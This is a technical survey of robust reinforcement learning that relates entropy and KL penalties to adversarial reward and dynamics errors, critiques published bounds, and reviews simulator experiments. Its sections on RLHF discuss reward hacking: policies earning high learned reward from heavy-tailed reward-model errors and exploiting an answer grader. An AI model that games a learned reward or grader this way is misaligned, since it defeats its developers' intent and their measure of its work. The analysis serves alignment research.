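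A higher temperature also appears to reduce robustness. In a two-armed problem, raising both rewards by λ log 2 is just enough to bring them into the set. The required increase is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 1.39 at λ = 2, so the set shrinks as the entropy bonus grows. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a higher temperature makes the policy less robust, a result they call "somewhat surprising".

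Brekelmans and colleagues trace both oddities to the missing reference policy. The entropy bonus equals λ log A minus the KL penalty, so it adds λ log A to the reward at every step, before the adversary acts. In the two-armed example, subtracting log 2 from 2.31 gives 1.62 again. With the uniform reference restored, the constraint becomes Σ exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ A. The adversary's set of allowed rewards then contains the original reward and grows with the temperature λ. With two arms, the largest possible cut to either arm's reward is λ log 2, which now rises from 0.69 to 1.39 as λ doubles from 1 to 2.

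The correction leaves the policy unchanged as long as every policy receives the constant for the same number of steps, as in the never-ending discounted problems that Brekelmans and colleagues study. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the plain entropy bonus also rewards the agent for taking longer to get there.

The inequality behind Theorem 4.1 also bounds the damage from a specific error. Eysenbach and Levine consider a reward that subtracts the squared distance between the action and a target a*. Suppose that the correct target is d away and the correct penalty is half as strong. Integrating exp(r − r̃) over actions shows that the policy's true expected reward is at least the MaxEnt objective minus d² + 0.92 per step. (The printed derivation includes an extra log 20, which makes the bound looser than necessary.)

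A designer may instead have a list of candidate rewards. Eysenbach and Levine then search for a training reward r with Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1 for every r′ on the list. The MaxEnt objective with r is a lower bound on the return under every candidate, and the method chooses r to make this bound as high as possible. For two arms with candidate rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2), the best r is 0.69 for each arm. The bound is then 1.38, and the resulting policy chooses each arm with probability 1/2, which guarantees an expected reward of 1.5. On ten random five-armed problems, the method averaged 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward. Choosing the arm whose lowest candidate reward is highest achieved 56%, and choosing arms uniformly achieved 60%.

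### Other penalties, other sets

Several uncertainty sets can share the same worst case. Derman and colleagues start with a set and derive the penalty from it. In their set for a KL penalty, each action's reward can fall by at most λ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), independently of the others. For the regularized policy in the bandit, this set includes every pair of rewards that are both at least 1.62. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that their own set is larger and has a curved boundary. For example, it includes rewards of 1.5 and 2.1, under which the policy earns 1.66, but excludes 1.5 and 1.8, under which the policy would earn 1.58, less than the guaranteed 1.62.

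Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence changes the shape of the set of rewards the adversary can choose from, and the policy may stop randomizing. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two arms, whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, a temperature of 0.1 and a penalty based on squared probability ratios. The optimal policy always chooses the first arm, and the adversary's best reply changes the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95. The first arm is still better, so randomizing would not help. With a KL penalty at the same temperature, the policy would choose the second arm about 5% of the time.

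### An adversary who knows where the policy goes

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare the usual bonus with one for state entropy, the entropy of the distribution d(s) of states that the policy visits. They show that this bonus also has an exact reward adversary. Let Δ(s) be the average cut in state s, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, and let S be the number of states. The two constraints are

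policy entropy: average over visited states of λ log[ (1/A) Σ exp(Δ(s, a)/λ) ] ≤ ε, summed over actions;

state entropy: λ log[ (1/S) Σ exp(Δ(s)/λ) ] ≤ ε, summed over states.

Against policy entropy, the worst-case cut is λ log(A π(a | s)) + ε, which the adversary can compute from the action probabilities in that state alone. Against state entropy it is λ log(S d(s)) + ε, which requires knowing how the policy spends its time across the whole environment. (The paper's table of worst-case rewards leaves out the constants λ log A and λ log S.)

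For example, a robot might move among four rooms and have two actions, with λ = 1 and ε = 0. Under one policy, the robot picks its action by a fair coin toss at every step but spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others. Under another, it follows a fixed patrol that divides its time equally among the rooms. The table gives the largest loss per step that each adversary can cause.

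| Policy | Policy-entropy adversary | State-entropy adversary | Adversary for both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, 70% of time in one room | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fixed patrol of all four rooms | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Against the coin tosser, the state-entropy adversary cuts the reward in the favourite room by 1.03 and raises it by 0.92 in the others. The policy-entropy adversary can do no harm, since the actions are already uniform. Against the patrol, the result is reversed. Neither bonus is a stronger version of the other, so the choice between them depends on whether the designer distrusts the reward for particular actions or for particular places.

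The temperature λ determines how much the adversary can concentrate reductions in reward on a few states. Ashlag and colleagues prove that as λ approaches 0, no state's reward can fall by more than ε. As λ grows without limit, only the average fall over all states has to stay within ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the adversary could then lower a single state's reward by 10, for instance by removing the reward at the goal.

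State entropy is harder to measure than policy entropy. With the usual nearest-neighbour estimator in D dimensions, the error shrinks like n^(−1/D) for n sampled trajectories, compared with n^(−1/2) for policy entropy. Halving the error takes about four times as much data for policy entropy and, in ten dimensions, about a thousand times as much for state entropy. Maximizing state entropy estimated from one run at a time can also make the policy deterministic. In a small grid, the policy with the highest single-run estimate takes the longest route to the goal every time, because that run visits the most states.

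### Learned rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on an estimated reward. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimizer trains the language model to score well while penalizing its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this training. This is the same regularized objective, but with a reference policy that is far from uniform. The only randomness in generating a response comes from sampling the model's words, so we can treat a whole response as one action.

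Let r̂ be the learned reward, u the true utility and X = r̂ − u the error. The same inequality for entropic risk gives, for every policy π,

E_π[u] ≥ E_π[r̂] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ log E_π₀[ exp(X/λ) ].

The last term is the entropic risk of the error under the reference model, with θ = 1/λ. If this term is 0 or less, the true reward lies in the adversary's set and the regularized score is a lower bound on true utility. Otherwise, the lower bound is the regularized score minus this term.

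Suppose that λ = 0.1 and the reward model is wrong about a single response, to which the reference model gives probability exp(−120), as is typical of a 100-word text whose words each have a probability of about 0.3. Overrating the response by 11 has almost no effect on the bound, and overrating it by 12 changes the bound by only 0.07. Overrating it by 20 changes the bound by 8, and the optimal policy may then produce little else. The KL penalty protects against an error of up to about λ log(1/π₀(y)) on a response y, so it protects against large errors only on responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce.

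Even inside the set, the guarantee concerns average utility and does not correct the reward model's rankings. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the odds of the first against the second after training are exp((r̂₁ − r̂₂)/λ). If the reward model scores the worse output 0.5 higher, then at λ = 0.1 the trained model produces it about 148 times as often as the better one.

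### When the errors have heavy tails

The bound is useful only if the entropic risk of the error is finite. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the reference, the risk is σ²/(2λ). If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, the risk is infinite at every temperature.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the failure is real and not just a weakness of the bound. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. The construction raises the total probability of outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least c to the mean.

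Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then have probability one in a million. A policy that raises that probability to 1% adds 20 to the average error, at a divergence of 0.082. A policy that instead raises the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 20, at a divergence of 0.00015. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the average error could rise by at most 0.41 at the first divergence and 0.017 at the second.

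When true utility is light-tailed, its change from the reference model approaches zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies earn unlimited learned reward while being no more useful than the reference model. They do not claim that training must find these policies, since the objective also has high-scoring policies far from the reference. This failure cannot occur if the reward is bounded. When the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true utility without bound. Independence is a strong assumption that they expect to fail in practice.

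Kwa and colleagues find the same problem when, instead of applying a KL penalty, one keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence, if the errors are heavy-tailed, expected utility returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because error accounts for more and more of the selected responses' scores.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) tested open reward models for heavy tails. The rewards that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave to 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed, but its rewards for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests therefore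 found little sign of the heavy-tailed failure in these models, but they measured the reward rather than its error, and later reward models may behave differently.

A different divergence can close the loophole in some cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two policies, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is about 4.6 for both thresholds, so moving further into the tail no longer reduces it. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence bounds how much the reward can be inflated when its tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/x².

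Other recent guarantees rely on assumptions that rule out the problem. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the losses of a learner whose class of reward functions is too simple to contain the true one. The bounds require some function in the class to be within a fixed distance of the true reward for every context and action, which excludes heavy-tailed errors. The main results also require the learner to know that distance. The learner keeps observing noisy true rewards, whereas a language model trained against a fixed reward model does not. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists objectives that are robust to reward misspecification among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

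Training can steer the policy towards regions where the reward model is accurate, instead of limiting its distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between the accuracy of the reward and the flatness of the objective around the trained policy, and penalizes large gradients. Across its language-model experiments, this penalty worked better than a KL penalty. The resulting policies won more comparisons judged by a GPT model, and on mathematics tasks the penalty kept the policy from exploiting the model that graded the answers.

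## Entropy bonuses and errors in the dynamics

An error in the transition kernel is harder to handle than an error in the reward, because it changes which states the policy visits. The exact equality between an entropy bonus and a reward adversary depends on those visits staying fixed. For dynamics errors, Eysenbach and Levine instead give a lower bound, but it is false as printed, and the corrected version guarantees much less about entropy. An exact penalty for dynamics errors exists, but it depends on the value function.

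### A guarantee for a different reward

Theorem 4.2 of *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* covers tasks of T steps with positive rewards, no discounting and a temperature of 1. The guarantee is for r, but the policy trains on a pessimistic reward,

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(P(· | s, a)),

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. Let J(π) be the MaxEnt objective for r̄ under the nominal kernel P. The theorem states that

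min over P̃ of { E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + policy entropy } ≥ T exp( J(π) ).

The adversary may choose any kernel P̃ that satisfies

E[ Σₜ log Σ P(s′ | sₜ, a) / P̃(s′ | sₜ, a) ] ≤ ε,

with the inner sum over all actions a and next states s′. The limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

The logarithm in the changed reward makes the policy averse to low rewards. Rewards of 4 and 4 over two steps score higher than rewards of 1 and 9, although the second pair has the higher total. The factor 1/T also shrinks the reward relative to the entropy bonus. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives 1 at every step of a 100-step task. The optimal policy then picks the better action with odds of 10^(1/100) to 1, or only 50.6% of the time.

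The transition-entropy term rewards the policy for going where outcomes are noisy, which should leave the adversary less to exploit. Computing the term requires a model of the noise, unless the noise is the same everywhere, in which case the term is constant. Eysenbach and Levine list this requirement as a limitation.

Most people train on the ordinary reward, so the theorem has to be applied in reverse, from the training reward to the reward that is protected. If the noise is constant and the training reward is R, the protected reward is proportional to exp(T × R). In a 100-step task (T = 100), a step with R = 1.0 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with R = 0.9. The paper warns that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

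### One step that breaks the bound

The theorem's inequality fails in a simple example with one step, two actions, a single next state, a reward of 1 for either action and a uniform policy. The pessimistic reward is log 1 + 0 = 0, so J equals the policy's entropy, log 2, and the right-hand side is exp(log 2) = 2. The adversary can't change the dynamics because there is only one next state. The left-hand side is therefore the reward plus the entropy, 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, which is less than the 2 required by the inequality.

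The gap widens with the number of steps. Over ten such steps, the left-hand side is 16.9 and the right-hand side is 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240.

The appendix proof starts from the plain return, without the entropy on the left, which makes the failure slightly worse. Its first steps are sound. They rewrite the return under P̃ as a reweighted return under P, and then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The result is

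log E_P̃[ Σ r ] ≥ log T + (1/T) E_P[ Σ log r ] − E_P[ Σ KL(P ‖ P̃) ],

where each sum runs over the T steps and each divergence compares next-state distributions.

The mistake comes when the proof turns the adversary's limit into a payment. An adversary with a limit of ε gets the first ε of change for free, so the payment version must subtract ε. The appendix leaves that term out. With the term restored, the bound is

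min over P̃ of E[ Σ r ] ≥ T exp( J(π) − ε ).

In the one-step example, the nominal kernel has a constraint value of log 2, so ε must be at least log 2. When ε = log 2, the corrected bound is exp(log 2 − log 2) = 1, the actual return.

The reward theorem still holds without the same term because its adversary can satisfy the constraint at ε = 0 by raising rewards. The dynamics adversary cannot do the equivalent, because P̃ is never above 1. The ratios P/P̃ for a single action therefore add up to at least 1, and with A actions the inner sum is at least A. No kernel satisfies the constraint unless ε is at least T log A. That is also the largest entropy the policy can have over T steps, so the policy's entropy can never outweigh the missing term.

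### More entropy, more protection?

Lemma 4.3 is the source of the claim that a larger entropy bonus buys a larger uncertainty set. It gives the size of the set as

ε = T × E[ −log P̃(s′ | s, a) + H(π(· | s)) ],

so for discrete states ε is at least the policy's total entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that designers can enlarge the set by raising the entropy coefficient.

Substituting this ε into the corrected bound cancels the policy entropy and leaves the earlier inequality with the KL divergence, which holds for every policy, random or not. A large ε is also a poor measure of protection, because with 1,000 actions and deterministic transitions, ε has to reach 6.9 per step before the set contains even the nominal model.

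A second problem with the lemma is that its derivation doesn't require the adversary's probabilities to sum to 1. Omitting this constraint leaves a lower bound valid, since it only gives the adversary more freedom, but it does affect an exact formula for ε. In the adversary's solution, P̃(s′ | s, a) is proportional to 1/π(a | s) and is the same for every next state. These values can sum to 1 over next states for every action only if the policy is uniform.

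Randomness helps a little if the set stays fixed, because the constraint sums the changes over all actions. Suppose each of two actions leads to G or B with probability 0.5, and the reward is 2 in G and 1 in B. (Letting the reward depend on the next state does not affect the proof.) At ε = log 5, the adversary can apply all the allowed change to the one action a deterministic policy takes, but must split it between both actions if the policy chooses each with equal probability.

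| Policy | Nominal mean | Lowest mean in the set | Corrected bound | Bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 5.66 |
| Always a₁ | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 2.83 |

The coin raises the true guarantee by about 5% but doubles the corrected bound, so the corrected bound greatly exaggerates the benefit of the randomness. Maximizing it is still legitimate, and ε doesn't affect which policy comes out best. The printed bounds are above 2, the highest reward available.

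### The linear-Gaussian example

The paper illustrates the set with a state and an action that both lie between −10 and 10. The next state is a linear function of the two, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by β. Redoing the integral gives the condition

β²/2 + 4.61 ≤ ε/T.

(The printed constant is 1.04 higher because of an arithmetic error.) The set therefore contains bounded shifts of the next state, which seem like a useful kind of model error to include.

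The accompanying guarantee is weak. A uniformly random policy has an entropy of 3.00 here, and the noise has an entropy of 1.42. Allowing a shift of β = 1 requires a budget of 5.11 per step, so the bound is multiplied by exp(3.00 + 1.42 − 5.11), or one half, at every step. After ten steps, it is less than a thousandth of its initial value. A policy whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 has much lower entropy, and its bound falls to about 1% of its initial value after a single step. The inequality with the KL divergence gives a stronger guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy's entropy. For the same error, its bound is multiplied by 0.71 per step for either policy.

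The set also needs a larger budget to cover a shift in the next state when the noise stays the same. On an unbounded state space, Eysenbach and Levine note, the adversary must increase the noise, because a kernel with the original variance has an infinite constraint value. This rules out even the nominal kernel. On the bounded interval, with the nominal next state centred at 0, a shift of 1 requires a budget of 13.5 without extra noise and 5.11 with it. This is because the constraint weights all next states equally, however unlikely they are, so the thin tails of P̃ dominate the sum. A steady push that the simulator leaves out, with no change in the noise, is among the errors a designer would most want to cover, but this set includes it only when the budget is very large.

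The adversaries in CVaR and entropic risk cannot introduce events that the nominal model rules out. The KL inequality allows for such events because its divergence runs in the other direction, from the altered model to the nominal one. If the simulator has no slipping and the real robot slips with probability 0.1 at each step, the divergence is only −log 0.9 = 0.105 per step. Rewards are positive, so the runs without a slip, which have probability 0.9^T over T steps, already guarantee a minimum expected return. This protection weakens quickly as tasks get longer, and again it doesn't come from the entropy bonus.

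### The same bound for state entropy

Ashlag and colleagues prove a similar result for state entropy and keep the budget in it. Let d and d̃ be the distributions of states the policy visits under the nominal and altered kernels. Their Theorem 3.3 states that

min over P̃ of E_P̃[r] ≥ exp( E_P[log r] + λ( H(d) − log S ) − ε ),

where the expectations average over the policy's visits. The set contains every kernel with

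λ log[ (1/S) Σ ( d(s) / d̃(s) )^(1/λ) ] ≤ ε, summed over the S states.

This set contains the nominal kernel even at ε = 0. The entropy term is never positive, because log S is the largest entropy that S states allow. More state entropy can therefore shrink the penalty, at most to zero, but it doesn't enlarge the set's budget, which the designer picks. Doubling ε covers larger errors and lowers the bound, but it doesn't change which policy has the highest bound.

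Suppose one of the four rooms from the reward example gives a reward of 4 and the others give 1, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Suppose also that for each pattern of visits in the set, there is a kernel that produces it.

| Policy | Nominal mean | Lowest mean in the set | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of time in the best room | 3.10 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Equal time in all four rooms | 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

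The adversary can cut the concentrated policy's time in the best room from 70% to 21%, and the even patrol's from 25% to 14%. The concentrated policy loses 47% of its reward and the even patrol loses 19%, but the concentrated policy still has the higher worst-case reward because it started with much more. High entropy makes a policy less sensitive to these changes but doesn't necessarily give it the best worst case.

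Adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves the set unchanged and, unless the policy is uniform, lowers the bound. Changing the kernel alters how often the policy reaches a state but not how it acts there, so the randomness of its actions adds no protection. For the fixed patrol with two actions, the bound falls by half. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are tight, and they report that policy entropy often helps in experiments.

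### Why an entropy bonus cannot be exact

Better proofs might tighten these inequalities, but no proof can turn them into an equality of the kind that holds for rewards. Theorem 4.1 of Ashlag and colleagues considers any regularizer Ω(π, P) that depends on the policy and the nominal kernel but not on the reward. If Ω is not zero everywhere, no uncertainty set of kernels, even one that varies with π and P, satisfies

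min over P̃ of E_P̃[return] = E_P[return] + Ω(π, P)

for every reward function.

To prove this, suppose every state and action gives the same reward c. The return is then the same under every kernel, because it doesn't depend on which states the policy visits. The equation therefore reduces to Ω(π, P) = 0 for every policy and kernel. Policy entropy, state entropy and any combination of the two violate this condition.

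A small extension of the argument rules out the simplest kind of inequality, in which the nominal return plus a fixed entropy term is a lower bound on the worst-case return for all rewards. Suppose some kernel in the set lowers the policy's return by 1 unit. If we multiply all the rewards by 1,000, it lowers the return by 1,000 units, but the entropy term doesn't change. The inequality can therefore hold for all rewards only if the adversary cannot lower the return. The bounds above avoid this problem by taking the exponential of an average logarithm, so that they scale with the reward. The theorem does not rule out bounds of that form.

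It also leaves open whether two objectives with different values might still lead to the same policy. In the three-state example, a large entropy bonus and the robust objective lead to nearly the same policy when both actions share the same p.

Entropy regularization can also make a policy much riskier. Ashlag and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that for any temperature and any CVaR level, there is a problem in which the regularized policy's CVaR is arbitrarily worse than that of the ordinary optimal policy. In their construction, the policy chooses between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same mean. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on the spread of the gamble's outcomes, so the regularized policy takes the gamble nearly half the time.

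Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives −901 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, for a mean of −0.1. Ordinary training picks the safe action, which has a CVaR of 0. At λ = 1, the entropy-regularized policy gambles 47.5% of the time, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −214. Changing the gamble's rewards to −9,001 and 1,000 keeps its mean at −0.1 but lowers the policy's CVaR to about −2,140.

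Some of that CVaR comes from letting the adversary bias the agent's random choice of action, but preventing this changes little here. If the real chance of losing is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the regularized policy earns −190 on average, while the safe policy still earns 0. This loss comes from an error in the dynamics, and the policy is exposed to that error because the entropy bonus makes it act randomly.

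### Penalties that use the value function

An exact penalty must depend on how much the policy would lose by arriving in one state instead of another, which the value function v measures. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derive such a penalty for norm balls in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*.

Fix a policy and a state s. The adversary adds a table of changes D(s′, a) to the nominal transition probabilities, subject to ‖D‖ ≤ ρₚ, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The most it can take from the one-step update is

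max over D of −γ Σ π(a | s) D(s′, a) v(s′) = γ ρₚ ‖π(· | s)‖ ‖v‖, summed over a and s′.

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when D points directly against the products π(a | s) v(s′). The norm of that table of products is the norm of the policy times the norm of the values. A second ball of radius ρᵣ for changes to the rewards adds ρᵣ ‖π(· | s)‖ by the same argument. The robust update for a fixed policy becomes

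v(s) ← Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] − ‖π(· | s)‖ ( ρᵣ + γ ρₚ ‖v‖ ).

No search over models remains. "Twice regularized" refers to the two norms, one of the policy and one of the values. For a different norm ball, the penalty uses the dual norms.

The policy norm acts like an entropy bonus. It is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so randomizing lowers the penalty. But the strength of this incentive depends on the value function, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus has the same λ everywhere. The policy norm appears only because the ball is s-rectangular, which means the adversary has to share one allowance among all the actions. If each action has its own ball, its penalty is ρᵣ + γ ρₚ ‖v‖ whatever the policy is. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, and randomizing gives no protection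 against errors in the dynamics.

### Kernels that lose probability

This penalty fails the constant-reward test. If every reward is the same, no change to the kernel can reduce the return, but the penalty is still positive because ‖v‖ is positive. The failure arises because the ball allows altered probabilities that don't sum to 1. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) call this noise assumption unrealistic and correct it in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*.

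Their correction requires the changes for each action to sum to 0. Subtracting a constant ω from every value then makes no difference to the adversary's gain, so the penalty can use whichever constant gives the smallest norm:

κ(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖.

This quantity measures how spread out the values are and replaces ‖v‖ in the update. For the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean. If the ball limits the sum of absolute changes instead, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. It is 0 when all the values are equal, as the constant-reward test requires.

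The correction can be large. Suppose an action leads to G with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, their values are 10 and 9, and the adversary can shift at most 0.1 of probability between them. The true loss is 0.1, before discounting. The matching Euclidean radius is 0.141 and κ(v) is 0.707, and their product is exactly 0.1. The original penalty, even with only these two states counted, is 0.141 × 13.45 = 1.90. It corresponds to transition probabilities of 0.495 and 0.305, which sum to only 0.8, as if the remaining fifth went to a state with value zero. Raising both values by 90 leaves the true loss at 0.1 but increases the original penalty to 19.9.

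The original version is still a lower bound on the robust return, since its set contains all the legitimate kernels in the ball. In the 2023 extension, Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the added constraint gives less conservative policies but requires some extra computation.

### Which errors the exact penalty covers

The exact results apply to rectangular balls around the nominal model, in which errors at different states vary independently. Uncertainty about a friction coefficient shared across states does not have this form. A large enough rectangular ball would cover it, but would also include many implausible combinations of errors.

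The balls also have to be small. Derman and colleagues require ρₚ to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S) for repeated updates to converge. With γ = 0.95 and 100 states, the limit is 0.0053, so no transition probability can change by more than about half a percentage point. If the ball instead bounds the sum of absolute changes, the limit no longer depends on S and rises to 0.053.

A second condition ensures that raising one state's value never lowers another's. It limits the radius to the minimum of Σ u(a) P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) over all vectors u and v of length 1 with no negative entries. This minimum is the smallest transition probability out of s, though Derman and colleagues write that its meaning remains unclear. The entries of such vectors sum to at least 1, so the expression can't go below that probability, and it reaches it when u and v each have a single nonzero entry. If any next state is impossible,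 the permitted radius is therefore 0. That excludes almost every gridworld, because a robot there can move only to neighbouring squares. With a positive radius, raising the value of a square the robot can't reach in one step would increase ‖v‖ and so lower the value of the robot's current square.

Kumar and colleagues keep the probability of impossible transitions at zero and restrict the adversary to the remaining states. The radius must still be small enough that no altered probability becomes negative, so rare transitions force it to be small. Like CVaR and entropic risk, the exact penalty can't account for a transition that the simulator lacks, such as a slip, because the adversary can't introduce one.

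### Solving the regularized problem

Choosing the best policy is simple when each action has its own ball: subtract the penalty and take the best action. With a shared ball the optimal action probabilities take an unusual form, which Kumar and colleagues work out. Write Q(a) for an action's nominal value and σ = ρᵣ + γ ρₚ κ(v) for the total allowance. For the Euclidean norm, the updated value x solves

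Σ ( (Q(a) − x)⁺ )² = σ², summed over actions,

and the policy chooses each action in proportion to (Q(a) − x)⁺. Actions worth less than x get probability 0, whereas an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including useless ones.

If two actions are worth 2 and 1, an error allowance of σ = 1 gives x = 1, and the policy always takes the first action. At σ = 2, x falls to 0.18 and the policy takes the second action 31% of the time. The policy randomizes only when the possible error is large compared with the gap between the actions' values.

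The penalty adds little computing time. According to Derman and colleagues, an update with S states and A actions takes time of order S × A, the same as for an ordinary MDP, compared with S × A × log(S × A) for a specialized method that handles one kind of ball. The method of Kumar and colleagues also matches ordinary MDPs up to logarithmic factors, and it uses a binary search for general norms. In a 5 by 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for a method that solved a minimization problem at each iteration.

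In the 2023 extension, Derman and colleagues add a version that learns from sampled transitions and prove that it converges to the robust values when each state-action pair has its own ball. Each learning step requires computing the norm of the current value table, which takes at most about S extra operations. A neural network has no such table, so they estimate the norm from a batch of stored states. They add up the squared values without dividing by the number of states, so doubling the batch increases the penalty by about 40% at the same ρₚ, and the radius no longer corresponds to a definite set of models.

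## Experiments in altered simulators

The theorems apply to policies that exactly optimize one objective against one set of models. A neural network trained on sampled runs only approximates the optimum, and designers rarely know which set contains the real errors. Experimenters test robustness more directly by training policies in a nominal simulator, changing the simulator, and counting how often each policy still succeeds. The results depend heavily on which change they choose and on how the policies differ besides their objectives.

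### CVaR and displaced obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested CVaR on the 3,312-state grid map described earlier. A vehicle crosses the map at a cost of 1 per move. With probability 0.05 it slides to a random neighbouring cell, and hitting one of the 80 obstacles adds a penalty of 40 and ends the run. They computed a risk-neutral policy and a CVaR policy at α = 0.11 on the nominal map. They then made 20 altered maps by shifting each obstacle to an adjacent cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times per map. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. Successful runs had an average cost of 18.137 under the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 under the CVaR policy.

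The 4% difference in cost understates the length of the detour. The start and destination are 48 cells apart, so these costs must be discounted, and the discount factor of 0.95 keeps the cost of any successful run below 20. Near that limit, a difference of 0.74 corresponds to about ten extra moves.

Discounting also reduces how much a crash adds to the total. A crash after 30 moves brings the total to about 24, only 6 more than a successful run. To avoid the detour, a risk-neutral planner would accept a crash probability of up to about 12%, even on the nominal map. A larger crash penalty might have made it take the longer route without any risk measure. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty moderate because computing time grows with it, and they give results for only one value. They also give no failure count for the unchanged map, so some of the 120 failures may not be due to the displaced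 obstacles.

The 400 runs provide less evidence than 400 independent runs would, because they share 20 maps. If an obstacle blocks the usual route on six maps, nearly all 120 runs on those maps will fail. Still, the gap between 120 and 5 is too large for a few unlucky maps to explain.

The guarantee for CVaR doesn't cover an obstacle in a cell that is free on the nominal map. The policy probably still worked because sliding and misplaced obstacles make the same cells dangerous, so a route that leaves room for sliding also leaves room for a misplaced obstacle. The optimality proof for the dynamic program that produced the policy is faulty, but the error doesn't affect the failure counts.

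### CVaR over many simulators

Designers can also build the errors they expect into the training model. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) drew the simulator's physical properties, such as mass and friction, from a distribution for every training run. At each iteration, the algorithm updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of a batch of runs. Small values of ε made learning unstable at the start, so the algorithm uses every run for the first few iterations.

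One test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, produced three policies, each trained on a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9. These policies fell over when the mass changed even slightly. EPOpt with ε = 0.1 trained a policy on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. This policy succeeded at almost every mass tested, and the added robustness hardly reduced performance.

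This comparison changes two things, because the EPOpt policy trained on many masses as well as on its worst runs. Setting ε = 1 would keep the range of masses and remove CVaR, but the torso-mass test includes no such policy. Another hopper test also varied ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and the policy with ε = 0.1 again coped with a wider range of simulators than the policies it was compared with. Concentrating on bad runs may well help, but the torso-mass result could come entirely from the variety of simulators.

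EPOpt doesn't quite optimize its stated objective, which is the policy's expected return averaged over the tenth of simulators where that return is lowest. The algorithm samples only one run per simulator, so an unlucky run in an easy simulator can take the place of an ordinary run in a hard one. In practice, it therefore protects against a mixture of bad luck and model error.

### Policy entropy and blocked routes

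An entropy bonus can leave a policy with several ways to reach the goal, although it doesn't directly reward keeping away from obstacles. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* tests this idea with simulated robot arms. The MaxEnt policies come from soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus.

| Task | Change after training | Test episodes | Entropy coefficient: MaxEnt, baseline | Result |
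|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck to a goal | Three 3 cm blocks in the way | 100 | 0.01, 0.00001 | MaxEnt often went around the blocks; the baseline almost always hit them |
| Press a button | Button appears closer or further away | 10 | 10, practically 0 | MaxEnt succeeded more often |
| Push a puck to a goal | Puck jumps in a random direction at step 20 | 100 per distance | Several values | Only the largest coefficient tolerated large jumps |
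| Insert a peg in a hole | Hole moves to the worst position that a search finds | Not given | Not given | Only MaxEnt succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm |

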